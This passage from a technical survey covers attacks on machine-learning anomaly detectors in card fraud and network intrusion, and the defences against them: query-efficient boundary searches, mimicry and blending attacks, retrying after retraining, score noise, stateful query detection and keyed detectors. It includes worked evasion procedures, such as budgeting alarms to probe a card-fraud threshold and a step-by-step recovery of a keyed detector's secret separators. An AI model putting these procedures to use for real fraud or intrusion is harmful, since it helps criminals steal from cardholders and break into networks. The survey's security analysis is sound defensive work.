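An attacker can often set off fewer alarms by making more queries that the detector accepts. The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break. Suppose a fraudster wants to find the largest accepted amount among 1,000 possibilities. Repeatedly halving the range takes ten queries but may set off ten alarms. Working upwards one amount at a time sets off only one alarm, after as many as 999 accepted payments. If the fraudster can risk two alarms, 45 queries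 are enough, going up in large steps until the first alarm and then in small steps from the last accepted amount. In card fraud, the accepted payments are themselves successful thefts, so the slow method may even be more profitable.

Nelson and colleagues also assume that the detector stays the same during the search. A fraudster who makes ten queries a day needs four weeks to make 280, and a bank may retrain its detector several times in that time. A bound that was correct in the first week can then be wrong in the third. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes such retraining as the defender's half of an arms race in which attackers adapt after each update. Retraining can also cause false alarms. *Classifier Evasion* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues) points out that if the detector learns to treat everything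 the attacker sends as an attack, queries from inside the normal region will make it flag genuine inputs nearby.

The least realistic assumption is probably that the attacker knows the features and can set them at will. The corner test changes exactly one feature at a time. If one feature is the total number of bytes in a connection and two others are the bytes sent and received, an attacker can't change just one of the three. A fraudster who changes the amount of a payment also changes any aggregated feature calculated from it.

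Lowd and Meek's own experiment shows that a search can take many more queries when there are many features and the attacker knows only some of them. They trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features, and let the attacker change only words from a list of between 1,000 and 23,000. The median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list. Half of the searches ended within 17% of the minimum cost, and none ended more than 50% above it. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered, which made up 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other. A spammer with a test account might be able to send that many queries, but a card fraudster could not.

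The cost function needs the same scrutiny. If every accepted input served the attacker equally well, they could use the one they already had, without making any queries. An operator who reports a query count should therefore also report the MAC, in euros or seconds of delay if possible. A detector that forces an intruder to slow down by only 1% offers little protection, no matter how many queries the intruder needs to find that out.

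### When neither region is convex

Most detectors in use have curved or broken boundaries, and attackers with label-only access evade them using decision-based search. Debenedetti and colleagues describe how most of these searches work. The attacker draws a line from the ideal attack to an accepted input and finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line. The attacker then tilts the line slightly, checks whether the boundary is closer in the new direction, and repeats.

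The methods differ mainly in how they choose the tilt. The Boundary Attack tries small random changes and keeps those that help. OPT runs a full halving search along each of many random directions to measure the distance to the boundary, then uses the results to estimate which way the distance shrinks fastest. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump use one query for each random direction instead of a full search. RayS moves every feature by the same amount, up or down, and flips the direction for whole blocks of features at a time.

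Debenedetti and colleagues compared them on an image classifier, counting a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the label the attacker wanted to avoid. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a change of a fixed size, measured as either ℓ₂ distance or the largest change to any pixel value.

| Method | Measure of change | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ₂ | 9,731 | 51% |
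| Boundary Attack | ℓ₂ | 4,555 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ₂ | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ₂ | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | Largest change | 328 | 74% |

Photographs have far more features than payments, and an attacker can change their pixels freely, so these counts don't predict how many queries a fraud detector would take. The share of queries that are flagged is more informative, since any search that keeps crossing the boundary will be flagged many times. Debenedetti and colleagues modified attacks to trigger fewer flags, which cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some of the modified attacks needed far more unflagged queries. The version of HopSkipJump for ℓ₂ distance cut flagged queries by less than half and needed at least 350 times as many unflagged ones.

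None of these methods can guarantee a result close to the MAC. In the earlier example with a narrow kernel (γ = 1), the detector accepts payments from 2 to 3, in a narrow range just below 5, and at almost exactly 9. A fraudster who wants to spend 21 and knows that 3 passes would try 12, 7.5, 5.25 and 4.125, get an alarm each time, and close in on 3. That is 18 below the target, 50% more than the MAC of 12, which a payment of about 9 would achieve. Nelson and colleagues' paper on open problems suggests that when the normal region is in separate pieces, no efficient method can guarantee near-optimal evasion unless it exploits the structure of the particular detector. A piece could lie arbitrarily close to the ideal attack without any query landing on it.

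If the region is convex, enough alarms prove to the operator that no lower-cost evasion exists. The operator loses this guarantee when the region is not convex. A search that ends at a cost of 18 then shows only that the MAC is at most 18, and no number of further alarms can rule out an evasion at a much lower cost. An audit by decision-based search can therefore reveal that a detector is weak, but it can't establish that the detector is strong.

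Leaked records are more useful to an evader here. A fraudster who learns that a payment of 9 was in the training data can use it without searching and save €600 over what the search found. Score access helps even more if the detector is an OC-SVM with a Gaussian kernel. In the earlier example with 50 support vectors and 20 features, recovering the support vectors and weights took a little over 1,100 exact scores. An attacker who recovers them has a working copy of the detector and can look for cheap evasions on their own computer, running as many queries as they like without anyone seeing the alarms.

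## Testing evasion in intrusion and fraud detection

The query counts above are for attackers who can set features at will, but a search over features may end at an input that no real attack could produce. A useful test has to check that the altered attack is possible and would still do its damage.

### Keeping the attack working

Suppose a connection sends 2,000 bytes in 40 packets over 4 seconds, and the detector's inputs are the packet count, the duration and the rate of 10 packets a second. An intruder who spreads the same packets over 8 seconds also cuts the rate to 5. A test that doubles the duration but leaves the packet count at 40 and the rate at 10 uses a connection that cannot exist. The intruder can also change some features in only one direction. For example, the intruder can pad the 2,000 bytes but cannot send fewer than the attack needs.

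Many published tests ignore these links. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) changes the features directly, by at most 0.1 on a normalised scale. It argues that an attacker could plausibly make changes of this size, but accepts that some may not correspond to real traffic. Even a tiny change to the duration alone makes it inconsistent with the rate.

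In card fraud, the attacker can't see the aggregated features, which change after each accepted trial payment because the payment enters the card's history.

Scaling down an attack to evade a detector can defeat the attack's purpose. Bhargava (2019), in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, gives the example of a thief who wants to make one large purchase with a stolen card. Bhargava expects such a thief to feed the detector fake data that looks ordinary, so that it accepts the full purchase after retraining.

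These constraints leave the attacker fewer inputs to choose from, so they can only raise the MAC, but they don't always make evasion impossible. *METANOIA* (2025) presents a detector that follows chains of events on a computer, such as one program starting another and then opening a file. The paper reports that earlier attacks failed against such detectors because an attacker has to preserve the chains' structure and time order. An attack in a later study evaded such detectors by automatically modifying system logs.

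Attackers often get feedback from the detector late or not at all. For example, an analyst may block a card after five payments, leaving the fraudster unable to tell which payment caused the alarm. The attacker then can't use a search that needs the detector's response to each input. They can instead train a surrogate, which is their own stand-in for the real detector, and privately search for inputs that evade it. Those inputs may transfer, meaning they also evade the real detector.

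### Designing the test

A tester can build these constraints in as follows:

1. Collect complete attacks and record what each must achieve, such as an amount stolen or a number of machines scanned. Set aside those that the detector already misses.
2. Divide the features into those the attacker sets, those that follow from them, and those out of reach, such as the card's history. Change the packets or the payment, then recompute the features.
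3. Allow only the feedback that a real attacker would get, with the same delay, and count the alarms.
4. Repeat the attack with the model file, with the training data, and with other data from the same source. Keep everything else the same.
5. Run the altered attacks on an isolated copy of the system. Report the share that both pass the detector and still work.

Some testers skip the fourth step and test only against an attacker with white-box access. Real attack methods are imperfect searches, so a model that withstands this attacker may still fail against a weaker one. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* argues that such a model will necessarily resist weaker attackers, which would be true if attackers made perfect use of what they know.

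*Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026) reports a case in which an attacker did worse with more knowledge of the detector. The attacker learned by trial and error to disguise port scans, which probe a machine for open services. A set of decision trees built with XGBoost was most vulnerable when the attacker knew nothing about the detector's features and least vulnerable when the attacker knew some of them. Against a convolutional network, the attacker did best with full knowledge. Both types of model normally learn from labelled attacks, so a one-class detector may behave differently.

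### Imitating normal data

Attackers have long used knowledge of normal data to evade detection. Wagner's mimicry attacks targeted stide, a detector that stores short sequences of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) from normal use and looks for unfamiliar ones. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* explains that the attacker can wait until the next step fits the program's normal behaviour, insert calls that have no effect, or find an equivalent sequence. According to the paper, this is probably not easy in practice, because the intrusions it examined contained many unfamiliar sequences and an attacker would have to hide all of them.

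Polymorphic attacks change their appearance each time, so no fixed signature matches them. An anomaly detector can still catch them because none of the variants looks normal. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues made the variants look normal by matching the statistics of each one to a profile of normal traffic. Kolesnikov, in *Advanced Polymorphic Worms*, considered a worm that, once inside a system, uses the normal traffic there as camouflage.

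To evade a detector, an attacker may need only the frequencies of the 256 byte values in normal traffic, not a copy of any message. *Exploiting n-gram location for intrusion detection* (2014) points out that an attacker who knows these frequencies can easily evade PAYL, an early detector based on them, by padding the malicious message. For example, if a 100-byte attack contains one byte value 20 times, and that value makes up 2% of normal traffic, the padded message must be at least 20/0.02 = 1,000 bytes long to match.

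Fogla and Lee (2006) proved that finding the best possible blend is NP-complete in general, but they also showed how to translate the problem into standard forms for which existing solvers can find near-optimal answers. The worst-case result therefore gives an operator little protection.

TANTRA, a more recent attack, learns the delays between packets in benign traffic and spaces malicious packets to match, without changing their contents (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025, *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*). It evaded one-class detectors, including autoencoders, and sometimes escaped detection completely. Ennaji and colleagues criticise the work on TANTRA for not exploring how the new timing affects other traffic statistics.

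*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) likewise assumes an attacker who collects benign traffic from connected devices and trains a surrogate model on it. An intruder inside a network can often record such traffic, so leaked training data helps only if the exact training records are more useful than a fresh sample from the same source.

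### Does having the training data help?

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues made almost exactly this comparison in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025). The electronic units in a car exchange messages over a shared network without encryption or authentication. The attacker controls one unit and sends false messages that other units may act on.

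All six target detectors learned from traffic without attacks, so they are one-class classifiers. Two are autoencoders, and the other four are neural networks that predict the next message and use the prediction error as the anomaly score.

The first of three attackers had the model and its training data, the second had only the training data, and the third had neither and trained a surrogate model on separate recordings from the same car. All three attackers tried three methods that use the gradient, which shows how each value in a message affects the anomaly score. Decay BIM changes every value by the same amount at each step, and the steps get smaller. L2 BIM changes each value in proportion to its effect on the score. DeepFool estimates the distance to the decision boundary and is designed to move the message just past it.

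The table shows the average change in the share of malicious messages detected, in percentage points.

| Method | Model and data | Training data only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay BIM | −7.8 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| L2 BIM | −20.1 | −5.7 | −5.2 |
| DeepFool | −30.9 | −10.4 | −10.4 |

Longari and colleagues conclude that knowing the exact model helps an attacker much more than having the training data, which helps little more than having neither. But the attacker with neither still had other data from the same car. The comparison therefore measures how much the exact training records add to other data from the car, which is what counts as a leak under the earlier definition.

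The results behind these averages differ widely. The averages are also not quite comparable, because only the "neither" column includes cases where the surrogate and the target have the same design. The next table leaves those cases out and averages Longari and colleagues' detailed results for L2 BIM over nine pairs of different prediction networks.

| Attack | Drop with training data | Drop with neither |
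|---|---|---|
| Moving one signal gradually to a false value | 26.3 | 11.3 |
| Adding replayed messages | 29.9 | 16.4 |
| Replacing messages with replayed ones | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Random values | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Moving one signal gradually to zero | 13.8 | 19.4 |

In the first three attacks, detection dropped about twice as much when the attacker had the training data. The last row shows the opposite, but its baseline appears to be wrong. In one test of this attack, the reported detection rates of the four prediction networks rose by 12 to 17 points, even though the messages changed by an average of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that small should barely affect detection. If the baseline is too low, the row understates how much the training data helped.

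A second dataset contained spoofing attacks carried out on a moving car. With the smaller autoencoder as the surrogate and DeepFool as the evasion method, most targets' detection rate for one spoofing attack fell from 100% to around 15%, whether or not the attacker had the training data. For the other attack, it fell about as far with the training data but stayed at 100% without it. The paper identifies the two attacks one way in its text and the other way in its tables.

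An evasion method can lower the detection rate by making the attack harmless. When the attacker set one signal to a false value, the method sometimes moved it back to almost what the real unit would have sent, so the detector accepted a message that achieved practically nothing. This happened with L2 BIM, so some of the benefit of training data in the table may come from such messages.

Messages also pass too quickly for the attacker to compute each change in real time. Longari and colleagues therefore tested whether attackers could prepare evading sequences in advance and inject them later. This often worked for two of the 12 message types, both of which have slowly changing values. For the other ten, the traffic rarely matched the situation the attacker had prepared for. The team had no test vehicle, so the experiments don't show how a car would have responded.

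Access to the training data sometimes helped the attacker, but access to the model helped more. When the attacker gradually moved one signal to a false value, L2 BIM with access to the model cut detection by the four prediction networks by about 47 points.

This distinction probably does not hold for kernel detectors. Neural networks usually start training from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data differ. Fitting an OC-SVM in scikit-learn involves no such randomness, so an attacker who has the training data and guesses the settings, which may be the library's defaults, can rebuild the detector exactly. The same is true of kernel density estimates and nearest-neighbour detectors. For all of these, leaked training data could be as useful to an attacker as white-box access, although nobody appears to have tested this in an evasion experiment.

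### Attacks on network and card-fraud classifiers

Several recent evasion studies report dramatic results against two-class classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of both attacks and normal events. These results don't carry over directly to one-class detectors.

Ennaji and colleagues attacked a random forest trained to separate malicious from benign network flows. Without access to the detector's alarms or scores, the attacker sent slightly altered traffic and watched for sudden changes in the detector's response time, processor load, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay. Statistical tests then suggested which traffic features had caused the changes. The attacker altered the features identified this way, which were duration, number of packets, and bytes and packets per second. Recall, the share of attacks detected, fell from 97% to 44%.

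The attack is only partly realistic. An outsider can time the detector's responses but normally can't see its processor load or memory use. The published procedure also adds a separate amount to each chosen feature without recalculating packets per second from the packet count and duration, so the three values can become inconsistent.

The false alarms cast more doubt on the result. The attack reduced precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, from 97% to 48%, and accuracy afterward was 48%. These figures are consistent only if about half of the test flows were malicious, which would mean the detector flagged about 48% of benign flows after the attack. An evader changes only their own traffic, but the test seems to have altered benign flows as well, so part of the fall in recall may come from a general disturbance of the data.

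Ennaji and colleagues also tried to catch the altered traffic with an isolation forest, but it flagged only 16% of it, and its ranking was no better than chance. However, they trained the forest on both benign and altered traffic, so it was not a one-class classifier. An isolation forest works best when anomalies are few, and the training data contained many examples of the altered traffic. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a forest trained only on normal traffic would perform.

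*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of 284,807 card payments to attack a logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of fraud. Moving each feature by 2.2 in the direction that made fraud look more genuine cut recall from 0.92 to 0.56. The researchers then gave 36 of the evading payments to a random forest, which classified 34 as genuine.

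A fraudster could hardly carry out this attack. To protect customers, the dataset replaces most payment details with 28 mathematical combinations of them. In one example, the amount changed only from 19.73 to 17.53, but each of the 28 combinations also changed by 2.2. The fraudster would have to find a real payment that produced all these changes at once. Both models were also trained on the same payments, so the high transfer rate doesn't show what an attacker without the training data could achieve.

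Recall stayed at 0.56 however much further the features moved. This is odd, because moving further in the right direction always lowers a logistic regression's fraud probability, so a large enough step should get every fraud accepted. The plateau probably reflects a numerical problem in the attack, and it is not evidence of a limit on the damage.

*Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* tested six supervised models and two unsupervised ones, which learn without fraud labels, on two real datasets. It used a surrogate model to craft payments meant to evade detection, then ran them against all eight models. The supervised models all largely lost their ability to identify fraud, while the unsupervised models were less affected.

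This may be because a two-class classifier detects signs of known fraud, so removing those signs is enough to evade it, whereas an unsupervised detector still flags payments that don't resemble the rest of the data. But a detector that is less affected by a transferred attack may still be vulnerable to one designed for it. In the automotive study, the four prediction networks were trained only on normal traffic, and attackers who had the model still cut their detection rates by more than 20 points on average. The larger autoencoder's rate fell by fewer than 5 points. Operators should also compare detection rates before the attack, because the rate of a detector that already misses most frauds can't fall much further.

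### Retrying after the boundary moves

An attacker can also leave the attack unchanged and wait for the detector to change. *Quantifying the Vulnerability of Anomaly Detection Implementations to Nondeterminism-based Attacks* (Ahmed and Neamtiu) examines three ways this could happen. In a restart attack, the operator refits the detector with the same data and settings, but random choices during fitting move the boundary. In a resource attack, the operator switches to faster, less precise settings under heavy load. In an inconsistency attack, the operator moves to another software package that implements the same method differently.

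Ahmed and Neamtiu tested isolation forests, OC-SVMs, the local outlier factor and robust covariance, which fits a Gaussian to the data while limiting the influence of extreme records. They used 55 datasets and the scikit-learn, R and Matlab packages. The table shows the average share of anomalies that a detector correctly flagged in one run but accepted as normal after a single restart. For the tuned column, they chose the settings that gave the fewest changes on each dataset.

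| Method | Package | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | scikit-learn | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| Isolation forest | Matlab | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Robust covariance | scikit-learn | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Robust covariance | Matlab | 0.1% | 0% |
| OC-SVM | Matlab | 17% | 3.7% |

The local outlier factor and the OC-SVM in scikit-learn and R always give the same result on the same data, so a plain restart doesn't help an attacker against them.

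Some attacks benefit far more from restarts than others. On a dataset of wine measurements, scikit-learn's isolation forest accepted an average of 23.6% of the flagged anomalies after one restart. Only 70% passed within 50 restarts, whereas practically all would have if every anomaly had the same 23.6% chance each time. The rest probably lay too far from the boundary.

An isolation forest's classifications can change between runs because each tree is trained on a random sample of the data. Averaging over more trees reduces this noise by the square root of the increase in their number. Going from 50 to 500 trees should then cut changed classifications by a factor of about √10 ≈ 3.2, if records are spread evenly near the boundary. On a spam dataset, Ahmed and Neamtiu found that the average number of changed classifications fell from 11.3 to 2.8, a factor of 4. The larger forest took about ten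 times as long to run.

The same trade-off makes the resource attack possible. Using 50 trees instead of 100, and sampling 64 records per tree instead of 256, cut the running time by about half. But the share of flagged anomalies accepted after a restart rose from 4.4% to 5.7%, and the share of normal records that became false alarms rose from 2.9% to 6.3%. An attacker could wait for a busy shopping day, or flood the system with traffic, to force a switch to the smaller settings.

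Changing packages usually had a larger effect. Moving an isolation forest from scikit-learn to R let through an average of 17.6% of the anomalies it had previously flagged. Moving an OC-SVM from scikit-learn to Matlab let through more than 80%. Different defaults may explain much of this, because scikit-learn's ν of 0.5 leaves about half of the training records outside the boundary, and a package that leaves fewer outside will accept many of them. Average changes for the local outlier factor stayed below 0.5%. Before changing packages, an operator should match the settings and compare both detectors on the same attacks.

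The restart attack works only if the operator refits the detector. Many systems load a saved model when they restart, which leaves the boundary unchanged. With a fixed random seed, refitting on the same data gives the same boundary, although new data can still move it. Retrying is also riskier in some settings than in others. A login page may allow 20 attempts an hour, but a fraudster could lose a card on each attempt.

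An operator who retrains regularly can measure the risk by fitting the detector 20 times with different seeds and running the same known attacks through each version. The share of attacks that at least one version accepts estimates the share an attacker could get through by trying each attack once after each of 20 retrainings.

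## Limiting what queries reveal

An operator can make a detector harder to attack, often without retraining it, by changing what outsiders learn from its answers. These defences don't help against someone who already has the model file, or against attacks that need no queries. Pastrana Portillo (2014), in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, studied classifiers that look for web attacks by counting characters. Without querying these classifiers, an attacker who knew the features and what typical traffic looked like built their own model and inferred from it that they should avoid the lower-case letter i. They replaced every i with a capital I in an SQL injection, which smuggles database commands into a web request. The altered injection still worked and got past four classifiers.

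### Restricting the answers

The table lists five defences, roughly from the cheapest for the operator to the most costly.

| Defence | Membership inference | Reconstruction from scores | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide scores | Slightly harder | Blocks the kernel fit | Label-only search still works |
| Round scores | Slightly harder | Takes many more queries | Label-only search still works |
| Delay or batch answers | One wait | One wait | One wait per search step |
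| Limit queries per account | Almost no effect | Slower | Slower |
| Withhold reasons for alarms | Removes an extra clue | Little effect | Slower |

Hiding scores has little downside if they are hidden only from outsiders, since analysts can still work from a ranked list of alarms. Without scores, the kernel fit no longer works, but membership tests still do. In the earlier autoencoder example, hiding the exact margin only reduced the likelihood ratio from 22 to about 15.

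Rounding keeps the scores useful to more people, but an attacker can recover the lost digits with extra queries. Suppose a detector with a Gaussian kernel rounds to two decimals and returns 0.31 for one input and 0.32 for another. The exact score is 0.315 somewhere on the line between them, and the attacker can find that point by repeated halving. Twenty queries narrow the search to about a millionth of the line. At 20 queries per score, the earlier reconstruction from about 1,100 exact scores would take about 22,000 queries. This is a rough estimate, because the theorem assumes random query points and these are not random. The method also fails far from the stored records, where every score rounds to 0.00.

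Batching slows an attacker who needs one answer before choosing the next query. If the operator releases answers once a day, the corner search described earlier takes seven days, one for each step, because the attacker can send all 40 queries of a step together. The attacker could instead test all 127 possible cost levels in one batch of 5,080 queries and finish in a day. Reconstruction from scores also takes only one batch, since none of its queries depends on an earlier answer.

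A bank can't wait a day to approve a card payment, and an intrusion detector that delays blocking a connection gives a real attack more time. A shorter delay is still useful if it is the same for every answer, because it hides differences in response time. Pastrana Portillo points out that an attacker may be able to use those differences to tell an alarm from an acceptance.

If each account is limited to 50 queries a day, the 280-query corner search takes six days and the reconstruction about three weeks. An attacker with 20 accounts could finish the search within a day and the reconstruction in just over a day. The limit hardly affects a membership test, which may need only one query. A separate limit on alarms is probably better because few honest customers set off many, but a patient attacker can work within it, as in the earlier egg puzzle.

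Detailed reasons for an alarm can save an attacker much of the search. If an explanation names two of the 20 features as the cause, the attacker can change only those two, and the corner search needs at most 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 queries instead of 280. They may miss a better evasion that uses other features, but they may not care. Analysts need the reasons to judge alarms, so the operator can keep the details for them and give customers a general message. However, a customer whose payment is blocked by mistake then has less information to support a complaint.

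### Random noise on scores

Noise makes each score less informative, but an attacker can average it away if the detector draws fresh noise for every answer. Averaging n answers to the same query reduces noise with standard deviation σ to σ/√n. To detect a score difference δ at two standard errors, the attacker needs

n = (2σ/δ)² repeats.

For a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, an attacker who knows one of the two scores exactly needs 400 repeats. Comparing two noisy averages takes 800 repeats of each.

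Larger differences take far fewer repeats to detect. In the autoencoder example, the average margins with and without the payment were 0.05 apart, which 16 repeats would detect. Distinguishing the earlier pair of payments, €450 and €550, from a single €500 payment would take at least 6,400 repeats, because the scores differ by at most 0.0025. Noise of this size therefore hides the details of a tight cluster much better than it hides an isolated customer.

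Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, write that a defender can easily stop score-based evasion by truncating the scores or adding noise to them. That seems too optimistic when the attacker can repeat queries, and neither measure affects label-only attacks.

Noise can help an evader if the operator adds it to the score before comparing the score with the threshold. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, an attack that scores 0.05 above the threshold gets through 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 84%. It is safer to use the exact score to decide whether to raise an alarm, and to add noise only to the score that users see.

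The operator can stop an attacker from averaging away the noise by fixing it for each input, for example by computing it from the input and a secret number. A repeated query then gets the same answer. But the attacker can query the 400 amounts from €4,135.01 to €4,139.00 instead of repeating €4,137. If the true score barely changes over that range, averaging these answers works almost as well as averaging 400 repeats with fresh noise. The operator could give all amounts in that range the same noise, but the attacker can then make small changes to another feature. Averaging answers can't remove noise added during training, as in differential privacy, because every answer comes from the same fitted model.

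### Noise that adapts to probing

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, add noise to the detector's inputs instead of its scores. They call this defence adaptive feature poisoning, though it doesn't alter the training data. It is aimed mainly at what they call silent probing, the attack described earlier that relies on signals such as response time instead of alarms.

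The defence first records a baseline of normal traffic and of the signals an intruder might watch. When those signals shift suddenly, it looks for the traffic features that have moved furthest from the baseline. It then changes each of these features by a random amount between −ε and ε before the detector sees it, where

ε = ε_base + α × (deviation from the baseline).

With ε_base = 0.01 and α = 0.1, a feature with a deviation of 2 gets noise of up to 0.21 in either direction. All other features get noise of up to 0.01, even when nobody seems to be probing.

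Ennaji and colleagues tested the defence on a random forest detector against silent probing, evasion prepared on a surrogate model, and a search along the decision boundary. They report that the defence prevented successful evasion without reducing the detector's accuracy. In their earlier test without the defence, silent probing more than halved recall, though the true loss may be smaller. There are also reasons to doubt that the defence would work against an attacker who knows about it.

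The noise is fresh each time, so an attacker can average it out over repeated queries. Even without averaging, an attacker who changes one feature can tell roughly where the boundary is, because noise of up to 0.21 cannot change the answer for an input further away than that. The noise can also let an attack through. If the attack lies 0.05 on the alarm side of the boundary, the noise moves it into the normal region 38% of the time. An attacker might overload the system to trigger stronger noise, then try borderline attacks repeatedly.

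It is also unclear how well the defence hides signals such as response time, because it changes the numbers the detector receives but not how long the real packets take to arrive and be processed.

### Watching for suspicious sequences of queries

A single query from an evasion search may look harmless, but hundreds of them together often form an obvious pattern. Stateful detection stores past queries and looks for such patterns. The simplest version compares queries from the same account and raises an alarm when too many are similar.

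Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, built a defense for network traffic that keeps up to 500 recent flows from each source address. A neural network reduces each flow to three numbers, placing similar flows close together. The defense raises an alarm when the average distance from a new flow to its 200 nearest neighbours is too small.

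The query detector was tested on neural networks trained on labelled traffic, against five label-only attacks that changed only timing and volume features. Without any defence, these attacks succeeded up to 35.7% of the time. The detector caught four of the five at the 201st query, as soon as it had 200 earlier flows to compare, and the fifth by about the 208th. Stopping an attack at 201 queries is a large reduction, since one search in the study used 35,215.

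Zhang and colleagues added the query detector after retraining the networks on altered attacks. For networks that only separated malicious from benign traffic, the detector cut the attacks' success rate by a further 12.4 percentage points on average. One attack method then never succeeded, and the other four still succeeded about 6% of the time. Most of these successes took a single query because the network had already mistaken the original attack for benign traffic, which no query detector can prevent.

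The system produced no false alarms on simulated traffic, but Zhang and colleagues built that traffic from the training set. A real network may have a backup program that opens an almost identical connection every minute. That program would produce the 200 similar flows in three hours and 20 minutes, and the operator would have to add an exception for it.

An attacker can also stay below the limit. The 280-query corner search needs only 140 queries from each of two addresses, so neither reaches 201. An attacker with one address can mix in unrelated traffic. With four unrelated flows for every search query, the buffer of 500 holds only about 100 search queries, so the other 100 nearest neighbours have to come from the unrelated traffic, which raises the average distance. Zhang and colleagues chose a buffer larger than 200 because they expected attackers to try this.

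#### Comparing queries across accounts

Blacklight, a system for image classifiers, handles multiple accounts by comparing each query with past queries from all accounts. It computes short fingerprints of small pieces of the image and flags a query that shares too many fingerprints with an earlier one. Lee, Fang and Chang showed that an attacker can make two images that are similar in the way that matters but have different fingerprints. Another attack, OARS, adds random changes to its queries and adjusts those changes until the system stops flagging the queries. To catch these queries, the operator has to count less similar inputs as a match, which causes more false alarms.

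Comparing card payments across accounts would probably cause more false alarms than comparing photographs. Thousands of customers buy the same coffee at the same price, so their payments look alike even though none of them is searching for the detector's decision boundary.

#### Counting queries near the boundary

Boundary detection counts how many of an account's queries fall near the decision boundary. An anomaly detector could do this by counting scores close to the threshold. An attacker can again use several accounts. Lee, Fang and Chang also note that someone who can submit queries near the boundary is already close to success. The count could also flag honest customers with unusual habits, whose payments often score near the threshold.

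#### Adding the order of the answers

To reduce false alarms, Lee, Fang and Chang use similarity only as a first step. Their system compares queries with fingerprints that depend on secret random numbers, so an attacker can't easily prepare images that avoid a match. For each group of similar queries, it then checks whether the classifier's scores depend on earlier scores, as they should in an attack, because the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. A surveillance camera also sends many similar pictures, but Lee, Fang and Chang expect those pictures' scores to vary independently.

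On image classifiers, the system detected every attack sequence in some tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. The paper reports 97% and 42% for earlier systems. The system also held up against the OARS attack.

A false-positive rate of 6% is still too high for automatic blocking. If 10 of a bank's 10,000 accounts belong to attackers, a system that catches all 10 would also flag about 600 honest customers, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts would be malicious. The assumption about harmless queries may also fail, because they can look like an attack. If a company's nightly backup grows a little each day, its connections could be similar and their anomaly scores could rise steadily.

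Stateful detection mainly slows evasion searches. A membership test may need only one query, and an attacker who prepares an evasion on a surrogate model sends the real detector a single finished attack. The reconstruction attack on kernel detectors uses random queries spread over the normal data, so they don't cluster around one input. A limit on the total number of queries is more likely to slow this attack.

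### Detectors with a secret key

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Mrdovic and Perunicic applied this idea to anomaly detectors in *Kerckhoffs' Principle for Intrusion Detection* (2008). Their detector led to Keyed IDS (KIDS, 2010), in which both the model of normal traffic and the anomaly score depend on a secret key.

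The 2008 detector splits the contents of web traffic into words and stores every word it finds in normal traffic. A new packet's anomaly score is the percentage of its words that the detector has not seen. The detector's key is the set of characters that separate words. If the separators are "=" and "&", the text "user=anna&page=2" is split into "user", "anna", "page" and "2". If they are "a" and "e", the same text is split into "us", "r=", "nn", "&p", "g" and "=2". An attacker who doesn't know the separators can't tell which words the detector stores, so it is harder to pad an attack with familiar ones.

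The key barely harmed detection. With ordinary web separators, the detector learned about 33,000 words, and every packet of 15 test attacks scored at least 55, while most normal packets scored below 10. With a random 20-character key, it learned almost 42,000 words, and the lowest attack score was again 55. A 15-character key gave similar results.

#### Recovering the key

Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues showed in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) that an attacker who can query KIDS and see its responses can easily recover the key. They presented attacks for two settings, each needing only a small number of queries, and concluded that KIDS doesn't provide the security its designers claimed.

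The scoring rule of the 2008 detector shows how few queries might be enough. The following attack is a derivation for an attacker with score access, not one of the published attacks:

1. Find an ordinary request that scores 0, such as a visit to the site's home page. All its words are then in the model.
2. Choose a character to test. Submit the request twice in one packet, joined by that character.
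3. If the character is a separator, the packet contains only known words and scores 0 again. If not, the last word of the first copy and the first word of the second become one long word. The detector has almost certainly never seen it, so the score rises above 0.
4. Repeat for every possible separator.

Mrdovic and Perunicic drew their random keys from 119 characters. An attacker can test each character separately, so testing them all takes 119 queries, plus a few to find the ordinary request. Trying every possible key would take far too many queries, because there are about 2.5 × 10²² ways to choose 20 separators from 119 characters.

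#### A key recovered from alarms alone

Hiding the score would not have protected a similar defence in Anagram, a detector that stores short byte sequences from normal traffic. Its randomised version uses a secret mask to divide each packet into two or more sets of bytes, scores each set separately, and keeps the highest score. An attacker who doesn't know the mask can't tell where to put normal-looking padding.

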